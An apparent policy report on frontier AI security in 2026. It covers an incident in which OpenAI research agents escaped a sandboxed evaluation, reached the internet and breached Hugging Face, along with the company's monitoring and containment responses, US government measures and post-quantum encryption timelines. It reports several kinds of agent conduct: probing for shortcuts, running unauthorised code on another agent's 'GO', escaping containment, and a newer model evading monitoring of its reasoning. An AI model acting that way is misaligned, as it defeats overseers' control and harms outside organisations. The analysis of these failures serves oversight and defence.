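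OpenAI may have taught the agents some of this behaviour. During an earlier training run, the research model received rewards after probing its environment for shortcuts, which made such probing more common. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face because it recognised that this was unauthorised, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop transfers of private data.

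OpenAI had reasons to turn some safeguards off, since a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. That argument applies much less to monitoring, because monitoring a test doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not this evaluation. It later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

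That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring, and a monitor is likely to do well on an attack its designers have already studied.

### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then let work resume case by case. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August.

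The new security requirements covered work inside the company as well as releases. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes and designed its networks so that compromising one system should not be enough for an agent to reach the internet. It also required monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors examine the model's written reasoning and its actions, and they add roughly 20% to the compute used by the work they monitor.

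Staff must now pause suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. An hour would have been soon enough in July but may be too slow for later models that work faster.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave both models very hard ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of a later system card, describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

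On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet during training by exploiting a configuration mistake. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Detection was much better than in July, and a live incident is much stronger evidence of that than a replay. But containment had failed again, less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements.

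OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as it disclosed later that month in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the training environment. They found several ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while also hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

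OpenAI's most capable models now train on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead of the open internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts two earlier objections to cutting training off from the internet. An OpenAI security engineer had explained that thousands of researchers build and modify training environments that need many different tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden. He thought disconnecting data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa.

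OpenAI appears to have avoided the move to Iowa by restricting what the models can reach and leaving its data centres connected. This is much cheaper than the isolated network in the SL5 draft, but it protects less against thieves because an intruder can still look for a way in through the connections staff use.

Outside reviewers METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

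In November OpenAI described a central off switch called Control Room. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, and staff can stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough.

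This reverses the order of the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI measures a model and then decides what protection it needs. Under the new rule, staff must justify the protection before the agent starts work, including in training experiments and tests. Much will depend on the quality of their arguments. A safety case for the July evaluation might well have cited its isolated sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and believed to be secure.

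### The human insider

On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November says the recorder was hidden in toilet paper. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

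The alleged use of the AI tool resembles RAND's warning about companies' own AI assistants. A hidden recorder could also capture research ideas and strategy without access to the model weights.

Several former employees told Reuters the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many unrelated projects. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how easily China could infiltrate the company. He shared the memo with board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages.

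Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, which employees often modified. That weakness would help both human intruders and escaping models. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox involved in the July incident, so it isn't clear that the missing reviews contributed to the breach.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". It said that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository contains no model weights, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. These replies mostly describe current practice and say less about the years of warnings. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts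 and reached the main repository, with help from one of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI has changed its staffing as well as its rules. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters's sources. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) similarly reports that a quarter of its product engineers took part in an earlier security drive. Neither account establishes how long the engineers worked on security. In November OpenAI announced another drive with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, and raised its highest reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000 including bonuses.

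### Danger before release

The thresholds worked best at the release of a very capable model, the situation OpenAI had designed them for. OpenAI responded to evidence about Astra by tightening controls within days, delaying parts of the model's development and limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Without the framework, the company could have argued about whether the results mattered.

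They worked much less well for the research model. A company has to run a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, often with its refusals turned off. During the test, the model's abilities are uncertain and some of its protection is missing. It would be safer to contain every model under test as though it had already reached the next level up. OpenAI planned this way for High and could do the same for every evaluation.

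Capability thresholds also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but, in OpenAI's tests, far less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. A company needs to measure both, because a weaker model that often breaks rules may be more dangerous to leave unsupervised than a stronger one that rarely does.

Some security failures have little to do with model capability. The recorder would have been just as useful to a spy even if OpenAI's models had stopped improving in 2024, and staff could see too much code long before any model reached High. Regular inspections and fixed deadlines suit such problems better, because a company that waits for a model to cross a threshold may leave them unfixed for years.

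Release checks may also cover less of the danger in future. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping some future models inside the companies because those models are harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). An internal model would never go through release checks, but it could still sabotage research or escape, as OpenAI's internal-only model did in July.

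The next test of the framework may come in AI self-improvement. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach High in that category. Thezvi's review quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, which is worrying because OpenAI has made such monitoring central to its response. At Critical, which includes fully automated AI research, the 2025 framework again calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. If the gap between High and Critical were seven months, as it was in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have until June 2027 to specify them, but it would do better to start now.

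OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared capability thresholds for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards each time one of its models is about to cross a threshold. Requiring proof before the crossing would correct the worst feature of the Critical rule. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the requirement.

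They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter because OpenAI found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning mainly drove the July breach. A model given more time to reason could be much better at escaping than another model with the same perplexity.

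## United States government plans before and after Claude Mythos

Someone would need to enforce shared thresholds like those Altman and Brockman proposed, most obviously a government. Since July 2025 the United States has produced an action plan, a defence act, an executive order, a national security memorandum and an accord with leading companies. These documents place few binding duties on AI developers. The work sped up after April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding software flaws.

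### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, mainly to help American companies build and sell AI faster. The table lists the plan's security recommendations, taken from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online policy archive. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's group of AI testing specialists.

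| Recommendation | Who leads | Threat | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help developers protect their innovations | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | Hackers, insiders and others | None stated |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | The most capable states | Agencies will probably use AI with some of their most sensitive data |
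| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI threats | Homeland Security | Attacks on critical infrastructure | AI will become more useful for both cyberattack and defence |
| Add AI to plans for incident response | NIST | Failing AI systems | AI will be in wide use |
| Test leading models for national security risks | CAISI | Cyberattacks and weapons made with AI; backdoors in foreign models | New risks may appear "in the near future" |

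None of the five has a deadline. Only the data-centre standards name the most capable states as the attacker, and they are for military and intelligence use. For the private companies that hold the most valuable weights, the plan calls only for agencies to collaborate with developers against hackers and insiders. Even a willing company could not have learned from the plan how much protection to build.

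The assumptions are also too vague to plan a schedule around, because a shielded building takes years to build and "near future" could mean much less than that. NIST staff published their draft threat analysis for AI data centres a year after the plan. Three months later, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their practices for AI incidents, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then.

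### The argument over light oversight

Two weeks after the plan appeared, Arnold (2025) called America's approach "dangerously inadequate" in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He argued mainly that lead times for secure data centres and supply chains are far longer than the gaps between new AI models. He cited a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. In another attack, hackers could work out a small AI model's design from its hardware's power use.

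Arnold wanted stricter rules for riskier models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of the riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances.

He also set out the opposing argument that companies already have strong reasons to behave responsibly without regulation, because they want to avoid both Chinese dominance and a technical catastrophe. On this view, export controls on chips would meanwhile slow China down. Dario Amodei had proposed a compromise, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and plans, but Arnold replied that disclosure doesn't prevent spying.

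The companies' record since then supports Arnold on the result. Sixteen months after his article, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or just below SL3, so their own incentives had not produced protection against states. The government might not have done better, since the SolarWinds intruders got into several federal departments that had every reason to keep them out. Arnold infers that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights. The Google case he mentions is an alleged plot to steal AI technology and doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a leading model.

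The evidence for export controls is stronger. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks in which the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. Such a shortage limits what a thief can do with a stolen training method but hinders the use of stolen weights much less.

### What Congress required

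The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release has been part of this annual bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

Its strongest security provision, Section 1513, requires the Pentagon to write a framework for protecting the AI it acquires, including model weights and training methods, against theft and tampering. Contractors will have to give the systems that attackers want most protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). This could raise security at any frontier developer that sells to the military. But the requirements apply only through contracts, so they would probably not cover a research model that the Pentagon never acquires.

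Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a status update, due after 180 days on 16 June 2026. The framework must contain milestones, funding sources and measures of progress, so the law in effect requires the Pentagon to write a roadmap.

Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors demonstrate their security. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which it had planned for 10 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Pentagon can still impose the AI rules by other means, but part of the scheme that Congress expected it to use is now on hold.

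Section 1512 has firmer dates. It required a cybersecurity policy for the Pentagon's own AI by 16 June 2026 and a report on gaps by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. This provision comes closest to addressing the same threat as SL5, but the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) contains no deadline and doesn't oblige companies to follow the guidance.

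The act also creates a steering committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI progress, track rivals and plan for much more advanced systems. A standing committee can revise its assumption about AI capabilities as evidence arrives, which is better than fixing one in law. Its warnings probably wouldn't change much, however, because, as Kraus points out, the Pentagon's own AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

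### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved security partners under Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026) reports the first month's results. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 zero-days of high or critical severity.

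The Mozilla figure is the most reliable because Mozilla's engineers examined and fixed those flaws, while flaws that have only been flagged may turn out to be false alarms. The total is still far above the 15 zero-days that the Berkeley researchers found in 2025, so a plan can no longer treat such flaws as rare.

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore tested Mythos on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network whose owners are defending it.

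The number of steps matters for planning. If every step is equally hard and the outcomes are independent (a simplification), the chance of finishing depends on reliability as follows:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model with 90% reliability would almost always fail and might look harmless, but a few more percentage points would make it a serious attacker. Planners who watch only for completed attacks will get very little warning, so they should also track how far models get before they fail.

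Glasswing gave defenders a head start. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI developers are roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Counting from April, a Chinese model with abilities similar to Mythos would arrive in November or December 2026. To fix 10,000 flaws in eight months, software makers would have to fix about 40 a day, and then get users to install the updates.

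### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an AI order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) centres on "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by the government. Agencies were to develop a classified benchmark and choose the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models pass it. The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.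 The order expressly rules out using the section that contains these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies had a reasonable case against 90 days, because a review that long could outlast the gap between a leading developer's frontier releases. One tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the 2026 gap, but 30 days is a maximum, and companies can offer less without breaking any rule.

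Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test and avoids telling foreign states which abilities worry the NSA. But outsiders can't check whether officials have moved the threshold, and developers can prepare for it only if officials share enough detail.

A larger weakness is that the access period depends on a planned release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so there would have been no release date to count back 30 days from. OpenAI could have asked whether the model qualified, but it was not required to.

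Most of the order concerns defence against AI-assisted hackers. By 2 July, agencies had to prioritise protecting federal systems and form a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse was a response to the patching problem that Glasswing exposed. The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August. The order includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property, but it contains no programme for securing developers' weights apart from conditions on the government's own access.

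### The memorandum of 5 June

That programme is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days later. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint attack exercises, helping to vet staff, improving data-centre security and supporting research that companies cannot do alone.

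The list covers much of what was requested in Nevo's 2025 sprint proposal. Help with vetting would also fill a gap in the SL5 draft. But the list is optional, so an agency could comply by giving a few intelligence briefings and skipping the expensive items.

Officials also had until 3 September to write a roadmap for computing facilities, including high-security ones, for the government's national security work. A joint strategy setting basic AI security practices across the national security agencies was due a month later. Each agency must review its guidance every year as AI changes.

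Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and the memorandum as a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed few restrictions on companies. The testing and the partnerships fit that reading, but the rest of the memorandum fits it less well, since agencies must also make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay".

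The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, which could cause problems for safety. OpenAI has since built a central off switch for its research models, and some members of Congress want to make shutdown controls compulsory. A separate copy under military control might satisfy both demands, but it would create another set of model weights to guard.

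### An accord and two bills

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

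An outside auditor could be an improvement if the companies let it judge results as well as procedures. Anthropic's annual reviewer does not judge results.

The Frontier Act would make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Transformer describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

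| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit; assess the risks of internal use every quarter |
| Very large | Also retain an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore covers companies' internal models, which the June order largely does not. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident. However, compliance audits would test a company against its own framework, so a company that set modest security goals could pass.

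A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors also introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would probably not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and one of the models was internal.

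Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The main dispute over the Frontier Act was about state laws. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by 29 November.

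Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers their timing uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House.

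### Dates, money and review

The measures already in force differ widely as roadmaps:

| Measure | Dates | Money | Review rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, security parts | None | No sums | None for the plan as a whole |
| Defence act, Section 1512 | 16 June and 31 August 2026 | None in the section | One review and report |
| Defence act, Section 1513 | Status update only, 16 June 2026 | Pentagon must identify it | Progress measures required |
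| Defence act, Section 6601 | None | None in the section | NSA may update its guidance |
| June order | 2 July and 1 August 2026 | Depends on existing or future appropriations | None for the order; agencies must maintain the benchmark |
| June memorandum | 3 September and 3 October 2026 | Depends on existing or future appropriations | Annual review of agency guidance |

The memorandum comes closest to a usable roadmap because it has named owners, dates and a yearly review, but it lacks funding. Agencies can hold meetings and write strategies within their ordinary budgets, but they can't build high-security computing facilities. The memorandum's deadlines, all of which had passed by December 2026, are for policies, partnerships and plans, not for finished protection. The public can't easily judge whether agencies did the work well, because some of the most important results, including the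 benchmark and an annex to the memorandum, are classified.

The government also depends on a small number of specialists. CAISI has a role in most of the Action Plan's security recommendations, but its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than NIST, but a test built around cyberattacks will not detect a model that is dangerous mainly because it can automate AI research.

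### Two outside plans

Rosen and Covino wrote their playbook for IAPS while the White House was still considering what to do about Mythos. The playbook covers ten areas and gives a cost for one of them, at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

The playbook has two kinds of trigger. Intelligence officials would track foreign chips, models and research, and tie warning signs to responses agreed in advance, such as stricter export controls or more spending on automated defence. A separate emergency council would meet when an AI incident passed a set level of severity. Rosen and Covino leave officials to define the levels. They also want CAISI to negotiate access to models that companies use only internally, which would close the gap in the June order if the companies agreed.

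Fist and Khan work for IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's sprint proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that automates AI research. They want the government to specify when such automation would pose severe risks. A company that passed this threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing this research would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing to slow it without committing to do so.

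The two sets of triggers would respond to different dangers. A sudden advance by a Chinese developer would trigger the IAPS plan but not necessarily IFP's. Fast automation inside an American company might trigger IFP's plan but not the IAPS one, at least until it caused an incident. A government could use both sets if it fixed the trigger levels before a crisis. In November, Anthropic decided to treat its own research threshold as met although no single model had yet crossed it, which suggests that such levels are hard to define.

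If AI progress slows, much of the IAPS plan will still be useful. Existing models find serious flaws, so automated defence would help even if no better model appeared. A small pilot of a secure data centre would protect today's models. The least useful part would be the computing power that companies would set aside for automated safety research, because that research depends on AI becoming a competent researcher.

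Fist and colleagues require every recommendation on their list to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. Technology that helps society recover from AI-driven disruption easily meets this condition. Their case is less convincing for technology that would let rival countries verify an AI agreement, because it would have few uses if nobody needed an agreement. Developing it early could still be cheaper than trying to invent it during a crisis.

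Fist and colleagues first recommend that companies voluntarily publish data on how far they have automated their research, and second that Congress require disclosure of risk management and incidents. They argue that leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. They would keep some details of new breakthroughs from the public, as RAND's work on algorithmic insights suggests doing. The data would also let officials see a slowdown as it happens and postpone the most expensive facilities.

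## Encryption timetables and the warning of December 2026

The United States has firmer dates for replacing its encryption than for protecting AI models. Officials set the encryption dates by estimating when someone might build a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. In December 2026, they warned that mathematical discoveries by AI companies could also threaten encryption.

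### What AI companies use encryption for

A company would normally protect stored weights with symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles the data. Public-key encryption, which uses a pair of keys, is mainly used to let two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap, and to produce digital signatures, such as those on software updates.

Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key cryptography. In conference slides, Stern (2026) lists the algorithms approved for national security systems in the quantum era. The symmetric standard, AES-256, is already widely used, but the general-purpose public-key algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are new.

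Strong symmetric encryption doesn't help if a thief gets the key. If a company sends the key for its stored weights to a server under public-key encryption, anyone who breaks the public-key encryption can unlock terabytes of weights.

Links between sites are more exposed, because a spy who records an encrypted transfer of weights between two data centres has a complete copy to decrypt later. Caps on outgoing data don't prevent this, since the company itself is sending the weights. The SL5 draft's paired encryption devices guard against a flaw in one maker's product, but not against a flaw in an algorithm that both devices use.

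Signatures matter most for sabotage, because an attacker who could forge them could pass off malicious software as an official update to a server or chip. Confidential computing also depends on signatures, since the chip signs a statement of what it is running.

### The official dates

An executive order of June 2026 sped up the federal migration to post-quantum encryption. The dates below come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, except those for the purchasing rule, which come from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

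| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| 31 December 2027 | Commerce Department completes a pilot migration | Pilot project |
| End of 2030 | New methods for agreeing on keys | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
| End of 2031 | New digital signatures | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
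| 2035 | Complete the migration, allowing for risk and available products | Remaining federal systems |

Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for all federal systems from 2035 to 2030. MeriTalk, in a more detailed account of the budget office's memo, reports that the 2035 deadline still applies to the remaining systems, as do Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The dates apply to federal agencies and their suppliers, so a private AI developer can follow a slower schedule for most of its own systems.

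The assumption behind the dates goes back to 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor devised a method for finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to get a given result. The method would work fairly quickly on a powerful enough quantum computer, as Kahawatungu's *What is post-quantum cryptography and why does it matter* explains. RSA, one of the most widely used public-key algorithms, relies on those primes being hard to find. Elliptic-curve algorithms, the other common family, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

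Spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". But a forged signature is useful only at the moment of an attack, which is why signatures got an extra year, according to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*. On 1 October 2026 the NSA (2026) was still presenting its new measures as protection against quantum computing.

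### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether a migration is starting early enough. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration takes, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, the migration is already late.

Suppose an organisation must keep its data secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption and expects attackers to be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. Data it sends under the old encryption in year 7, just before the migration finishes, must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker can read it from year 12. The organisation is therefore starting its migration 5 years too late. If attackers can break the old encryption in 4 years, it is starting 13 years too late.

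| Years of secrecy (*x*) | Years to migrate (*y*) | Years until the threat (*z*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12 | 5 years late |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 13 years late |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 years late |
| 0 | 7 | 12 | 5 years to spare |
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 years late |

If the threat is four years away, the organisation will be seven years late even with a one-year migration, because it can't take back traffic that a spy has already recorded. The rows with zero years of secrecy are for signatures, which look safe if the threat is 12 years away but would be open to forgery for three years if it arrived earlier.

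The federal dates fail this test for long-lived secrets even under the quantum assumption. If an agency switches at the end of 2030 and its data must stay secret for 10 years, the old encryption must hold until the end of 2040. CNA reported that some experts see a significant chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2031.

For an AI developer, *x* is hard to set. Customers may abandon a model within a year, but one that could help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous long after that. The developer should therefore base *x* on what the model can do, not how long it will stay on the market.

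### What officials disclosed on 2 December

The NSA published three documents that day, which differ in tone:

| Document | Main message | Algorithms named |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | AI companies' discoveries affect some encryption in use, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" | None |
| The NSA's own release | The discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present a "significant threat" | None in press accounts |
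| Technical guidance | Operators should look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists | Several, none described as broken |

In the joint statement, the NSA and its partners link the discoveries to the latest models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems. They say that American companies disclosed the discoveries and that officials consulted those companies before judging the threat. The phrase "significant threat" comes from the NSA's own release, quoted in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

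Officials have not publicly identified the companies, the affected algorithms or the method of attack. They also have not said what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. On 30 November, hours before Anthropic published a separate set of results, two Democratic members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing on AI's potential to break encryption.

*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the guidance tells operators to check particularly for DSA, EdDSA, elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, outdated Diffie-Hellman groups and pairing-based cryptography. Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin report that the guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap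 for systems that operators can't yet upgrade.

### How cryptographers responded

Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Other experts urged calm, saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

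Some tried to infer what officials had not said. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, and that RSA and the larger P-384 curve might remain safe to use for a while. Xataka reports that Ryan Hurst objected, noting that the NSA had already dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 in 2015 and that nobody has confirmed an attack on it. According to Kahawatungu, Cloudflare chief executive Matthew Prince suggested treating both RSA and elliptic curves as affected.

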